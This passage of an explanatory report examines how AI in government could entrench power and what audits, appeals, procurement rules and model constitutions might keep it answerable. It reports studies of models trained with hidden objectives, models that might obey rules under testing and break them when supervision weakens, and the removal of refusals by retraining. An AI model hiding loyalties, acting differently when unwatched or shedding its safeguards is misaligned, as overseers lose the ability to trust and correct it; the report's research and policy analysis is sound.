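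Anthropic could also afford to lose the customer. The same CNBC interviewer said that the company had gone public the day before at a value of almost $2 trillion, about 10,000 times the maximum value of its 2025 agreement with the department. A small company that earned most of its income from one ministry would have found it much harder to refuse. In the end, neither side could make the other change its position on Anthropic's terms.

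The case therefore supports the view that rivalry among model companies limits what any one of them can demand. But the rivalry also weakened a possible check on the executive. A supplier can refuse to let a government use its product for surveillance, much as an official can refuse an improper order, but a government with many suppliers can more easily find one that will do what it wants. Hegseth could answer that other suppliers had no such objection, and in January he had ordered that every AI contract allow any lawful use.

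There is a good democratic argument for Hegseth's position. Voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive, and a supplier that can veto military decisions has power without public accountability. The limits it sets may also change when its owners or commercial interests do. But the department had accepted this supplier's limits in a 2025 contract, and it could have bought from someone else.

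Future presidents may start from a stronger position than Hegseth did. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the ruling could let the government use a law associated with hostile or compromised suppliers against domestic companies whose restrictions conflict with its aims. If the ruling stands, an administration of either party could threaten to exclude a supplier that resisted its demands.

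Most governments have much less leverage over AI suppliers than the United States does. A small country can choose among foreign models and use open-weight ones, but its contracts matter little to a large supplier, and it cannot compel a company based abroad to serve it. If its public services run on a foreign cloud, the supplier's home government may have more influence over the terms than the country that depends on the cloud.

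## Could the entrenchment become permanent?

Attempts to replace Horizon have failed for about a decade, but an effectively permanent arrangement would have to last for centuries, through dozens of governments that might want to remove it.

### Why a low risk of removal is not enough

Suppose a country changes its government every eight years, and the first new government has a 25 per cent chance of removing an entrenched arrangement it inherits. How likely the arrangement is to survive depends on what happens to that chance under later governments, as the table illustrates with invented numbers.

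| Chance of removal at each change of government | After a century | After 1,000 years | After a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 25% | 3% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| 25%, then 12.5%, 8.3%, 6.25% and so on | 44% | 24% | 4% |
| 25%, then half as much each time | 58% | 58% | 58% |

An arrangement that becomes somewhat harder to remove with age has a fair chance of lasting a century, but it can last indefinitely only if the risk of removal keeps shrinking fast. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, by the philosopher William MacAskill, calls this "lock-in escape velocity", where rulers use each period in power to secure a longer one.

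No ruler has become permanently entrenched so far. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) gives four reasons why past governments did not last: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of rulers, new technologies that changed people's values, and rebellion. The Egyptian pharaoh Akhenaten, for example, tried to stop his subjects worshipping any god but Aten, the sun disc. He built monuments with names such as "Sturdy are the Monuments of the Sun Disc Forever", but after his death the old religion returned and Egyptians demolished many of them.

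### How AI could preserve and enforce a goal

Finnveden and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person, could remove all four causes. Nobody has built such a system. Their argument has three steps, and each depends on its own conditions.

Permanent entrenchment first requires preserving a goal exactly. A constitution preserves its authors' words, but once they are dead nobody can ask them about a new problem. An AI system that had learned their views in detail could answer, and computers can copy it without loss. Suppose an institution keeps five copies, each with a 1 per cent chance of damage at a given point. If it always uses the version that most copies share, the chance of an error there is about one in 100,000. This works only if the copies fail independently, so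 the institution has to keep them in different places.

The second step is to build an institution that acts on the goal, with AI doing all the work that officials, police and soldiers do now. Its builders first have to solve the alignment problem, which is how to make AI reliably pursue the goals its designers intend. Finnveden and colleagues think solving a relatively simple version would be enough, because the institution would need only human-level AI and, if dominant, could ban competing AI.

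The AI also has to keep the same goals while it learns about a changing world. The institution could regularly reset its systems to a tested state, or restart an original copy to judge hard cases. MacAskill compares restarting a copy to conjuring the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution. A very cautious institution could also halt research in philosophy or technology so that its AI never faced a question it couldn't settle using the original goals.

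The third step, protection from outsiders, is politically the hardest. Finnveden and colleagues assume that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution and let it defend itself. It could then watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building a rival institution or weapons of mass destruction. It could recover from local disasters by keeping spare equipment and copies of its software around the world.

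Given these assumptions, Finnveden and colleagues consider the first and third steps solid and the second less certain, because they cannot rule out every way an AI system's goals might drift. They are most confident that a society on Earth could remain stable for millions of years, since it could stop changing. But they argue only that such stability is feasible, and say little about how likely anyone is to bring it about.

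They cite a then-unpublished analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. Rivals and rebels usually remove dictators before old age does, so ending ageing may matter less than it seems. The argument for permanence therefore depends mostly on whether rulers could defeat these opponents.

The same methods could also protect political turnover. Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that only a few approved processes, such as democratic votes, could change. An AI system with the fixed goal of holding fair elections and making the loser leave would remove Przeworski's puzzle about why defeated governments leave office. But voters would have to trust whoever built the system, and they could not easily replace it if they found a mistake.

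### MacAskill's estimate for this century

MacAskill builds on this argument to answer people who think that the effects of anything we do now, short of extinction, will eventually wash out. He adds further ways in which people could gain lasting control:

- Rulers could live indefinitely, or train AI systems to imitate them. If Stalin had been able to do this, he could have filled the army and the Politburo with copies of himself.
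- They could design later generations, including AI citizens, to support the regime, so they would not need to watch them.
- People could alter their own minds so that they never stopped believing in a religion or party.

MacAskill also expects fewer disruptions. Invention would slow once people had discovered most of what there is to discover. A single dominant power would have no rivals, and if defence became much easier than attack, even rival powers might indefinitely keep what they held.

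He estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future, or how widely the possible outcomes are spread around their average, will fall by about a third this century. This estimate is compatible with either an unlikely but total lock-in or a certain but partial one. Suppose the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with equal chances. The expected variance falls by a third if there is a one in three chance that events this century settle the outcome completely, and otherwise they change nothing. It falls by about the same amount if events are certain to move the chance of the good outcome from 50 per cent to either 79 or 21 per cent.

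MacAskill presents the figure as his own view and supports it by describing mechanisms, not with calculations from data. It concerns the whole future of civilisation and includes human extinction and takeover by AI, although he expects most of the reduction to come from other causes. It therefore does not mean that a government has a one in three chance of making itself permanent.

### Losing influence without a coup

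*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could permanently lose influence even if nobody set out to lock in a particular goal. Governments depend on their citizens for taxes, work and willing obedience. If AI did most of the work in the economy and the state, a government could fund itself by taxing AI profits and use AI to stop protests before they grew. Elections might continue, but politicians would ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws meant.

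Kulveit and colleagues warn that if voters try to use the state to protect themselves, this could move the problem rather than solve it. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people keep their standard of living but depend on the state for it, while the state no longer depends on them. A country that limits automation may also fall behind others that do not.

Turnover offers little protection against this. The residents of the block of flats could elect a new committee every year, but the elections would change very little if every committee used the same software to write its budget and followed the advice.

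Kulveit et al. and Davidson et al. both compare such governments to oil states, but the comparison is imperfect. Venezuela's voters kept removing the governing party even while the country relied heavily on oil. Oil states also still need people to serve as soldiers and officials, so they are not evidence of what a government would do if it needed almost nobody.

Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, thinks a few people could gain control while elections continue. In a December 2025 interview with Qureshi for 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, she imagined American parties using AI from large technology companies to choose candidates. The candidates would favour those companies and compete by offering voters larger payments. Voters would accept this because they were getting richer, and a small group would decide foreign policy and investment.

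Hadshar told Qureshi that past regimes fell partly because rivals conquered or outperformed them, and that a single dominant world power would have no such rivals. Several powers might also use AI to enforce a permanent deal dividing the world between them, though she is unsure that this is technically possible. She said she would not be very worried about extreme concentration of power if AI never advanced beyond its level at the time. In *New 80k problem profile*, she adds that one-person rule is difficult to reach without someone seizing power, so the gradual route she describes leads more naturally to rule by a small elite.

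Lost skills could deepen this dependence. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), a speculative scenario set around 2049, describes a loop in which institutions hand more decisions to AI as they lose the ability to deliberate, which weakens that ability further. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why recovery might fail. In its model, people with almost no skill left relearn it extremely slowly.

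Suppose, as a simplified example, that an agency's skill can grow by 20 per cent a year from whatever remains. An agency with 27 per cent of its original skill, like the office that lost its caseworkers over two terms, would recover in about seven years. With 1 per cent left it would need 25 years, and with nothing left it would never recover. But an agency can also regain skills by hiring foreign experts, studying old manuals or learning from AI. Losing skills could plausibly trap a country for a generation, but the trap would be permanent only if nobody anywhere could teach them again.

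### One turnover at the wrong moment

These arguments mostly concern rich countries or a dominant world power. A country with frequent turnover and a weak state looks like a poor place to build a permanent regime. A group would have to hold power long enough to automate the army, the police and the tax office, and it would need money and engineers that the state may not have. Many such countries also rent their AI from abroad. A ruler who relied on a foreign company's AI to run his security forces could lose control of them if the company, or its government, cut off the service.

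Renting gives only partial protection, however. A ruler who can get enough computers can run open-weight models on them himself, and a foreign government may prefer to keep a friendly ruler in office. The country may also remain dependent on its supplier however often its rulers change.

Frequent turnover also gives more governments a chance to make themselves permanent. Suppose one new government in twenty is willing and able to do so. A country that changes its government twice in a century has about a 10 per cent chance of electing one, while a country that changes it twelve times has a 46 per cent chance. Finnveden and colleagues make the general point that a society with some fixed chance each year of entering a state it cannot leave will eventually enter one.

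Many governments have been willing to make their rule permanent, but none has yet managed it. Fidesz had 16 years in power, a friendly media and a two-thirds majority, and still lost an election. As long as governments depend on human soldiers and officials, a one-in-twenty chance of permanent rule is probably a large overestimate. The danger from a single bad election therefore depends on whether AI has already removed the need for them.

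This could happen quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade while political institutions keep to their usual schedules. A government with a four-year term would then face forty years' worth of new technology before the next election. The party in office would make choices that ten successive governments might otherwise have shared. But the forecast may be wrong, and such rapid change could also make a government's early attempts at control obsolete before its term ended.

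Whether entrenchment becomes permanent depends more on the country's power than on how often its government changes. MacAskill says a single country could use AI to lock in its regime, but that the regime could last indefinitely only if the country came to dominate the world or could reliably keep its share of global power. A small state cannot guarantee either. Larger powers could invade it, stop selling it chips or offer its people a visibly better life, so its ruler could stay only as long as those powers allowed.

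An unstable major power is more dangerous because lock-in there could affect the whole world. Checks on the American president have weakened, and many of the companies whose AI other countries rent are American. One American election could therefore change who has leverage over the systems that many smaller countries use. But a president who wanted permanent control would still have to overcome the courts, state governments, rival companies and foreign powers such as China, and the country may be too divided for that to succeed.

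### What a claim of permanence has to show

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that concentration of power does not by itself establish permanent disempowerment. Anyone who predicts permanence has to explain why every realistic way of restoring people's influence would fail and remain unavailable. Neither a long delay nor a low estimated chance of recovery proves this.

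Sienicki and Sienicki also distinguish people's current influence from their chance of avoiding its permanent loss. In early 2024, Poland's new government had little influence over the Constitutional Tribunal, but it had a clear way to regain influence because the judges' terms were due to end.

By this standard, Finnveden and colleagues have the most complete argument, because they explain why rivals, rebels and the death of rulers would no longer bring change, but their conditions are also the hardest to meet. Kulveit and colleagues describe a more likely beginning, since companies and governments already have reasons to automate, but they explain less fully why voters could never elect a government that reversed it. Their best answer is that citizens could no longer use strikes, taxes or the threat of revolt to make a government respect an election result. For that to happen, AI would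 have to replace soldiers and police as well as office workers.

Sienicki and Sienicki set a demanding standard, because nobody can prove in advance that a loss will be permanent. Even a small chance of permanent loss may justify precautions. But evidence that AI could help a few people gain great power supports, by itself, only a claim about entrenchment lasting years or decades.

### What each duration requires

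Entrenchment for the shorter durations requires neither new technology nor an autocratic government. Sania and colleagues found that the features that help AI systems support authoritarian rule, such as merged databases and gaps in oversight, appear in both democracies and autocracies. The table separates permanence in one country from permanence worldwide because a single country also has to hold off outsiders.

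| Duration | Capabilities required | What has to fail | Closest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past the next election | Ordinary software or present AI that takes longer to replace than the time available | The new government lacks a replacement, or the votes or time to make a change | NHS platform, with Palantir until 2029 |
| For decades | A system that many services need and few people outside the supplier understand | Several governments in turn fail to fund a replacement or keep skilled staff | Horizon |
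| Effectively permanent, in one country | AI that can replace nearly all officials, police and soldiers and keep the same goals, plus a secure supply of chips and energy | Elections, courts and rebellion all fail, and foreign powers cannot or will not intervene | None |
| Effectively permanent, worldwide | The same, plus overwhelming military and economic power or AI that can enforce agreements between major powers | No rival power survives outside the arrangement, and no new technology or drift in the AI's goals upsets it | None |

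## What would keep government AI answerable after a change of power?

Horizon and the NHS platform stayed in use because nobody had a replacement ready. A government that abuses the AI it inherits does not want a replacement, so someone outside that government has to find out what the system is doing and be able to stop it. Peterson points out that defenders have to protect every point where officials can get a decision approved, whereas a hostile government needs only one that it can exploit.

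### Limits on review, and separate reviewers

The easiest safeguard to build is a limit on how often officials can put a proposal through AI review, since software companies already cap how often customers can use a service. An agency might allow three attempts and then send the proposal to someone outside the office that wrote it. No government is known to have tried this, so there is no evidence of its effect.

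Officials could get around the limit if they could run the same model elsewhere. Someone who knew the criteria could test a thousand wordings on a commercial account and submit only the one that passed. To prevent this, the agency would have to keep part of the test secret and let an outside auditor inspect that part. A hostile minister could also order technicians to raise the limit, unless another body controlled the settings.

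Peterson also wants to separate the people who review a proposal from those who put it into effect. Britain does something similar for surveillance. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister's warrant to intercept someone's messages usually needs approval from a current or former senior judge. The judges refuse very few requests, which may mean that ministers ask only for lawful warrants or that the judges defer to them.

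A government hostile to oversight can disable a separate review body by removing its members. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed the three Democratic members of the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which examines counter-terrorism surveillance. That left one member, too few for the board to take formal decisions.

### Fast appeal and reversal

Suppose software wrongly stops 1,000 pensions a month. If each appeal takes 18 months, about 18,000 people are without their pension at any time, compared with about 500 if each takes half a month. A rule that payments continue until someone has heard the appeal would protect nearly all of them, although the state would also keep paying some people who were not entitled.

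Quick legal remedies also reduce what a hostile government can gain. A newspaper that recovers its licence within a week can still report on the election. But since a Supreme Court ruling in 2025, American federal judges have usually been able to suspend a policy only for the people who sue, unless those people bring a class action. Automated decisions could harm many others while the case continues.

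O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether government AI could comply with court orders automatically. If a judge suspended a benefit cut, the software would stop applying it that day, without waiting for officials to act. Whoever ran the software could disconnect it from the court, but other people could see that defiance.

An appeals body can also fail without anyone abolishing it. The US Merit Systems Protection Board hears appeals from federal employees who have lost their jobs. From January 2017 to March 2022 it had too few members to decide cases, and about 3,800 piled up.

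### Expiry dates

An expiry date ends a power unless the legislature votes to renew it, so the power's supporters, rather than its opponents, have to win a vote. If the judicial laws that Poland's coalition inherited had carried an expiry date, the coalition could have waited for them to lapse instead of needing the president's consent to repeal them.

Expiry dates have a mixed record in the United States. When Congress expanded surveillance after the attacks of September 2001, it set 16 provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. But another deadline forced a vote in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden's leaks, and Congress ended the government's bulk collection of phone records. The last few temporary provisions lapsed in 2020. Expiry dates seem to work best when a scandal has given legislators a reason to reconsider the law.

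Expiry dates work badly for systems that people need every day. No legislature would let Ecuador's emergency call network lapse, so an expiry date there would be an empty threat. An expiry date on a safeguard helps the officials it is meant to restrain. After Watergate, Congress created independent prosecutors to investigate senior officials, but the law was temporary and both parties let it lapse in 1999.

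### Public registers and impact assessments

The governments of Canada, the Netherlands and Britain publish information about the algorithms they use, and Peterson cites all three as early examples of the rules that now apply to government AI.

- Canada has required federal departments since 2020 to complete a questionnaire before they automate administrative decisions. The score places a system in one of four levels of impact, and at the two highest levels a person must make the final decision.
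- The Netherlands opened a national register in 2022, after a scandal in which the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud. It lists more than 1,000 algorithms, but no general law requires agencies to use it.
- Britain made a standard form for describing algorithms compulsory for central departments in February 2024. A parliamentary committee found only 33 published records in January 2025.

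Compliance is the main weakness. In 2024 Canadian researchers listed about 300 automated tools in the federal government, but departments had published fewer than 20 impact assessments. Many of the tools did not need one, because the rule covers only systems that help decide individual cases. But a citizen relying on the published assessments would have missed most of what the government was using. All three countries also leave out much of their policing or intelligence work, where abuse could do the most damage.

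There is little evidence that registers prevent abuse. Journalists and opposition parties can use them to ask better questions, and a new government can use them to see which systems it has inherited. A hostile government could stop updating its register, or describe each system too vaguely to be useful. It could also abolish the body that makes officials release information. Mexico's governing party did this in 2024, when it used its large majority to amend the constitution and close the independent transparency institute. A ministry took over the institute's work.

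Peterson's argument also affects what a register should contain. If a register publishes the exact scores at which a system approves a proposal, insiders can more easily learn to meet them. It could instead list each system's purpose, supplier, error rate and number of reversed decisions, with the approval scores available only to auditors.

### Comparable AI for those who check the government

A tax office might make two million automated decisions a year. Twenty auditors who each read 50 files a day would need about nine years to review them all. An AI model could screen the files in days and pass on the 1,000 most unusual, which the auditors could read in a day.

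O'Keefe and colleagues suggest research into several AI tools for oversight. Government AI might send updates to legislative committees, answer their demands for documents automatically, or report abuse to them. Inspectors might use AI to examine a secret system without revealing its secrets, and officials might use it to pass on information anonymously. These tools could make up for some of the leaks that would be lost if AI replaced human staff, though nobody has yet shown that they would.

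Davidson and colleagues want trusted outsiders to have access to AI as good as the head of state's. Their list includes auditors, legislators from several parties, journalists and officials of friendly foreign governments. If a capability is too dangerous to share, they would at least let these outsiders see records of how the government uses it.

Auditors will probably find it harder to get a ministry's records than to pay for an AI model, since a parliament can buy a commercial one. Even a capable model can't help them if the ministry refuses to hand over its files, and the executive usually decides what those files contain. Auditors should also use a model from a different company than the ministry's, because two copies of one model may miss the same things.

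### Control shared between rivals

A system can also require the approval of people who do not trust each other. Davidson and colleagues propose that no single person should command enough military AI to stage a coup. Many officers could each command a small group of machines, or orders to a large group could require several people's approval, perhaps with a court able to veto unlawful orders.

Some civilian agencies already have rules, unrelated to AI, that prevent one party from acting alone. The US Federal Election Commission has six seats, no more than three of which can be held by one party, and needs four votes to act. This stops either party from using the commission against the other, but it also often leaves the commission unable to enforce the law. The commission lost its quorum in 2025.

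A deadlock over pension software would be worse than a deadlock over campaign finance. Requiring both parties' consent for changes to a system, but not for its daily operation, could limit the damage. Pensions would still be paid during a dispute, and neither party could secretly redirect the software. But the outgoing government's version would stay in place as long as its party withheld consent.

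### Independent agencies after *Trump v. Slaughter*

The usual way to protect a regulator from the next government is to make its leaders hard to dismiss. Congress did this in 1914 when it created the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. Its five commissioners serve seven-year terms, and the law let the president remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* describes two further protections, staggered terms and a limit on how many members can come from one party.

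In March 2025, Trump dismissed the two Democratic commissioners of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) because their service did not fit his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against her in *Trump v. Slaughter*, striking down FTC commissioners' protection from dismissal and overruling the 1935 precedent that had supported it. The majority reasoned that officials who use the president's power must answer to the president, who answers to the people. In a dissent quoted in NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump’s Power Over Independent Agencies*, Justice Sonia Sotomayor said the decision turned a duty to carry out the laws into "a license to act in defiance of those very laws".

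In *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, the Congressional Research Service expects the decision to reach beyond the FTC to other commissions that issue binding rules, judge claims and bring cases in federal court. The law professor Gillian Metzger told the ABA Journal that the majority made no exception for the civil service, although other precedents still protect ordinary federal employees.

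The court treated the central bank differently. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, it voted 5–4 to keep Lisa Cook as a Federal Reserve governor while her case continues, according to Ballotpedia. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that this was "in serious tension" with the FTC ruling, Talking Points Memo reported.

Congress could create a commission to oversee the government's AI. But if that commission could block an agency's decisions, it would probably be using executive power, and a president could dismiss its members. Limiting how many members can come from one party would not help much, because the president could leave the other party's seats empty. The Government Accountability Office is safer because it works for Congress and the president cannot dismiss its head, but it can only investigate and report.

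The majority's argument has some force here, because a president who can dismiss regulators can also remove those a defeated government appointed to protect its friends. The ruling therefore makes it harder for an American government to bind its successor, but also easier for the successor to misuse what it inherits. Other countries can still protect their regulators, and many do so in their constitutions.

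### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Developers could also build the safeguard into the AI. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents should obey the law even if their users want them to break it. The paper defines these agents as systems that do computer-based tasks as well as human experts. The law would place duties directly on the agents without giving them the rights of a person. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that a government should verify that an agent obeys the law before giving it any state power.

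Law has an advantage over a fixed list of values as a guide for government AI because a legislature can change it. A new government could pursue new policies by passing new laws, and the same AI would carry them out instead of preserving the old government's programme. Because the AI follows the law, it would also not obey the new government's illegal orders.

But someone has to decide what the law means. In February 2025 Trump ordered that he and the attorney general would give the authoritative interpretation of the law for the whole executive branch. An AI that accepted this would follow the law as the president read it. Davidson and colleagues consider three alternatives and find a danger in each:

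- If the AI follows what the authors of a rule intended, those authors gain power through intentions that nobody else can read in the text.
- If it predicts what a court would decide, the judges gain too much power. A supreme court that claimed command of the army today would find few soldiers willing to obey, whereas AI might comply.
- If it reads the text for itself, it may act on a loophole that no one had noticed.

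Their main recommendation is to test the rules and the models on as many unusual cases as possible before anyone relies on them. Even a system that interpreted the rules perfectly would not refuse a harmful order that was lawful. An AI system that followed Hungarian statutes would have helped the police identify people at the banned Pride march, unless its designers had told it that European law took precedence. Within-form erosion raises the same difficulty.

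Keeping the system answerable also depends on who can retrain it. Researchers have removed refusals from open-weight models with fairly little extra training, and a government with its own technicians could do the same. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) doubts that training can make obedience to the law last, even if nobody tampers with the system. An agent might obey the law during testing and break it when supervision weakens.

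A digital fingerprint would make tampering easier to detect. Davidson and colleagues suggest computing a short code from a model's parameters after training and storing it in several safe places. If the opposition and the courts each held a copy and had access to the running system, they could check whether anyone had altered the model. They could not tell from the fingerprint whether a change had improved the model or compromised it.

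### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Companies already train their models on written rules about power. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, tells Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can still check that power, and whether the person is acting openly. Helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society is one of a few things Claude must never do, whatever its instructions.

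OpenAI's Model Spec, as revised in late 2025, rules out using OpenAI's models for persecution, for mass surveillance or to erode participation in civic life. It also instructs models not to enforce the law on their own initiative, for example by reporting a user. Anthropic similarly tells Claude to avoid unauthorised whistleblowing for now, so neither company intends its model to replace the official who talks to a journalist.

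Claude also would not resist by quietly stalling, as officials often do. Anthropic wants it to refuse openly rather than do deliberately poor work while pretending to try. This is sensible for most customers, who need to know whether a task has failed. But it also lets a minister look for another model the same day, whereas he may lose months before he realises that his officials are stalling.

*Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the *California Law Review*, calls Anthropic's constitution for its AI models the most sophisticated document of its kind that any company has published. Klaassen and Schroeder (2026), in *The Code Is Not the Law*, object that calling it a constitution obscures who holds the power. Citizens did not vote for it, and the company can revise it. It applies to Anthropic's general models, and the company says some specialised models don't fully fit it.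 A country with weak courts would be relying on a foreign company's judgment of what is politically illegitimate there.

### Audits for hidden loyalties

A published rule is no protection if someone has secretly trained the model to break it. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend audits that look for hidden aims. A model with a secret loyalty might pass any test made up only of questions, so auditors would also need to study its internal workings, its training data and the code used to train it, including the record of who changed that code and when.

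In a 2025 experiment cited by Davidson and colleagues, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, failed. Real audits could be harder, because the hidden objective was much simpler than loyalty to a politician and the researchers were not trying to defeat a determined investigation.

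Davidson and colleagues also want to make such loyalties hard to plant. Different teams should control different stages of development, several people should review all the code, and security rules should apply to the chief executive too. An army should buy from several suppliers that do not all depend on the same underlying model, so that one disloyal company could not hand over control of the whole force. Autonomous weapons should have an off-switch that works even if their AI misbehaves. More tentatively, they suggest banning the use of such weapons against a country's own citizens.

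They accept that a powerful leader could remove many of these measures. They still expect some benefit, because a leader cannot remove all of them alone and may never consider a coup without an easy opportunity. Their proposals assume a democratic country, and most also assume that the country can make demands of the company that trains its AI. A small country that rents a foreign model would have to rely on audits that others commission.

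### When courts are weak

Many of these safeguards depend on accountability, which is missing in the countries that need them most. For example, a right of appeal offers little protection if the judge fears the minister. Some measures can still work, either because they take effect without anyone having to act or because whoever enforces them controls something the government needs.

| Measure | What still works when courts are weak |
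|---|---|
| Limits on AI review | The limit, while the supplier or another outside body controls the settings |
| Appeals | An automatic pause in the decision, until the government switches it off |
| Expiry dates | A new majority can let a power lapse, but a loyal majority can renew it |
| Public registers | Journalists, voters and lenders can use whatever the government discloses |
| AI for auditors and opposition parties | Analysis of published, leaked or shared records |
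| Shared control | A technical key that a rival party holds, but not a mere legal right to object |
| Models that refuse | Refusal, until the government retrains or replaces the model |

Outsiders can hold some of the resources a government needs. Guatemala is a good example because no party has won its presidency twice since 1985 and its courts have long been weak. In 2007, a UN-backed commission began investigating corruption alongside local prosecutors. Its work on customs fraud led President Otto Pérez Molina to resign in 2015, and he went to jail. His successor, Jimmy Morales, also came under investigation and refused to renew the commission's mandate, which ended in 2019. The commission had achieved what few domestic bodies could, but it needed each new president's consent to continue.

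Donors can attach conditions to their money, but the conditions work only while the recipient needs it. The World Bank helped finance an oil pipeline from Chad on condition that the government saved part of the revenue for future generations and let an oversight committee monitor spending. Once the oil was flowing, Chad's parliament abolished the savings fund. The bank suspended its loans in 2006, but high oil prices let Chad repay the pipeline loans ahead of schedule in 2008, and the bank withdrew. A donor that paid for a ministry's AI could require audits and exportable records, but it should expect the government to abandon those conditions if it later found another source of money.

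Treaties last longer, especially when breaking them leads to financial penalties. In 2021 the European Union's highest court fined Poland €1 million a day for keeping a disciplinary chamber that could punish judges. The European Commission deducted the fines from its payments to Poland. The Polish parliament abolished the chamber in 2022, although critics said its replacement was little better.

A treaty can also give domestic judges a power they otherwise lack. Dutch courts can test an act of parliament against human-rights treaties but not against the national constitution. In 2020 a court in The Hague used the European Convention on Human Rights to stop a government system that combined personal data to predict welfare fraud. That ruling required judges willing to rule against the state. The Council of Europe's treaty on AI, opened for signature in 2024, has no court of its own and lets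 governments exempt national security.

Foreign suppliers can act fastest. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military intelligence unit without an Israeli court order. It did so only after the *Guardian* reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. But the unit reportedly planned to move the data to another provider. A supplier with this power can also cut off services that hospitals depend on, so citizens who gain protection from their government become more exposed to a company they cannot vote out.

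### Safeguards that no successor can change

A rule that no future government could repeal would itself be a form of lock-in, even if it looks like the safest protection against a hostile government, and the rule might be mistaken. For example, a constitution written in 2026 that required a person to check every tenth AI decision might be far too weak by 2040, or might waste thousands of people's time.

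Some constitutions, such as Sweden's, require parliament to approve an amendment twice, with a general election between the votes. A similar rule could protect the limits on government AI. A new government that wanted to end auditors' access to its records would have to win a vote in parliament, face an election while the auditors were still at work, and then win a second vote. Where governments change often, its rivals would frequently control the second vote. The rule would also delay good reforms, but usually by no more than one term.

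The rule should protect the means of reversing decisions, not particular policies. It could cover auditors' access, the right of appeal and the expiry of surveillance powers, but not the choice of supplier or the criteria for a benefit. It would still not restrain a government that keeps winning elections. Fidesz won four in a row, so it could have passed any amendment both before and after an election.

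## What would keep AI suppliers replaceable?

Auditors, appeals and expiry dates restrain whoever governs, but the same supplier can stay through every change of government. The tax agency imagined earlier keeps an overpriced supplier because switching would cost 12 million and save only 10 million over five years. Laws and contract terms can make a supplier replaceable by lowering the cost of switching.

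### American rules on buying AI

In April 2025, the director of the US Office of Management and Budget ordered federal agencies to guard against dependence on a single AI supplier. The order, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22; Vought, 2025), has applied to new tenders and renewals of older contracts since 30 September 2025. Contracts must include terms that keep the cost of switching down. These can require the supplier to share its knowledge, let the agency move its data and models elsewhere, give the agency rights to code written under the contract, and make prices and licences clear. Suppliers may not train commercial models on an agency's non-public data without its consent.

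Agencies also have to evaluate AI systems with test data that the supplier should not see. This mainly checks quality, but it helps agencies switch suppliers too, because they can run the same test on a rival's product.

M-25-22 has large gaps. It exempts intelligence agencies, national security systems and common commercial products that include some AI, such as word processors. Yet dependence on office software is already expensive. The procurement lawyer Garland (2026) notes in *The coming AI reckoning* that the Department of Veterans Affairs alone pays Microsoft $930 million a year. M-25-22 also lets agencies plan their exit late, because they need to discuss data transfer only once they have decided not to extend a contract.

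Garland adds that companies offering AI assistants for a dollar or less generally include the chat window but not the programming interface. Agencies need that interface to build tools that can switch between companies' models. A former Air Force software chief challenged the deals, but the Government Accountability Office dismissed his complaint for lack of jurisdiction and did not consider whether the deals create lock-in.

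In October 2026, the US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, introduced a standard contract clause for AI. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the clause lets GSA suspend a supplier's language model at any time. If the government ends a contract because the supplier broke it, the supplier has to pay for removing the system, but only up to 25 per cent of the order's value. On a $4 million order, the agency would have to pay any removal costs above $1 million itself.

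Neither measure is a law. A new OMB director can replace M-25-22, just as Vought replaced the Biden administration's version, and until GSA completes a formal rulemaking, it can withdraw its clause. In its version, the Biden administration also told agencies to avoid depending on one supplier, so the aim has survived one change of government.

### The end of switching charges in Europe

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2854* (2023), usually called the Data Act, goes further by giving cloud customers a legal right to leave. It covers most services that run on a supplier's computers, which is how companies sell much of their AI. A departure has three stages:

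1. The customer gives notice, which the contract may set at no more than two months.
2. The supplier normally has 30 days to help with the move, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible.
3. The customer has at least another 30 days to collect its data, after which the supplier erases it.

Since January 2024, suppliers have been allowed to charge no more than their own costs when a customer leaves. From 12 January 2027 they may not charge exit fees at all. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that some suppliers dropped these fees well before the deadline.

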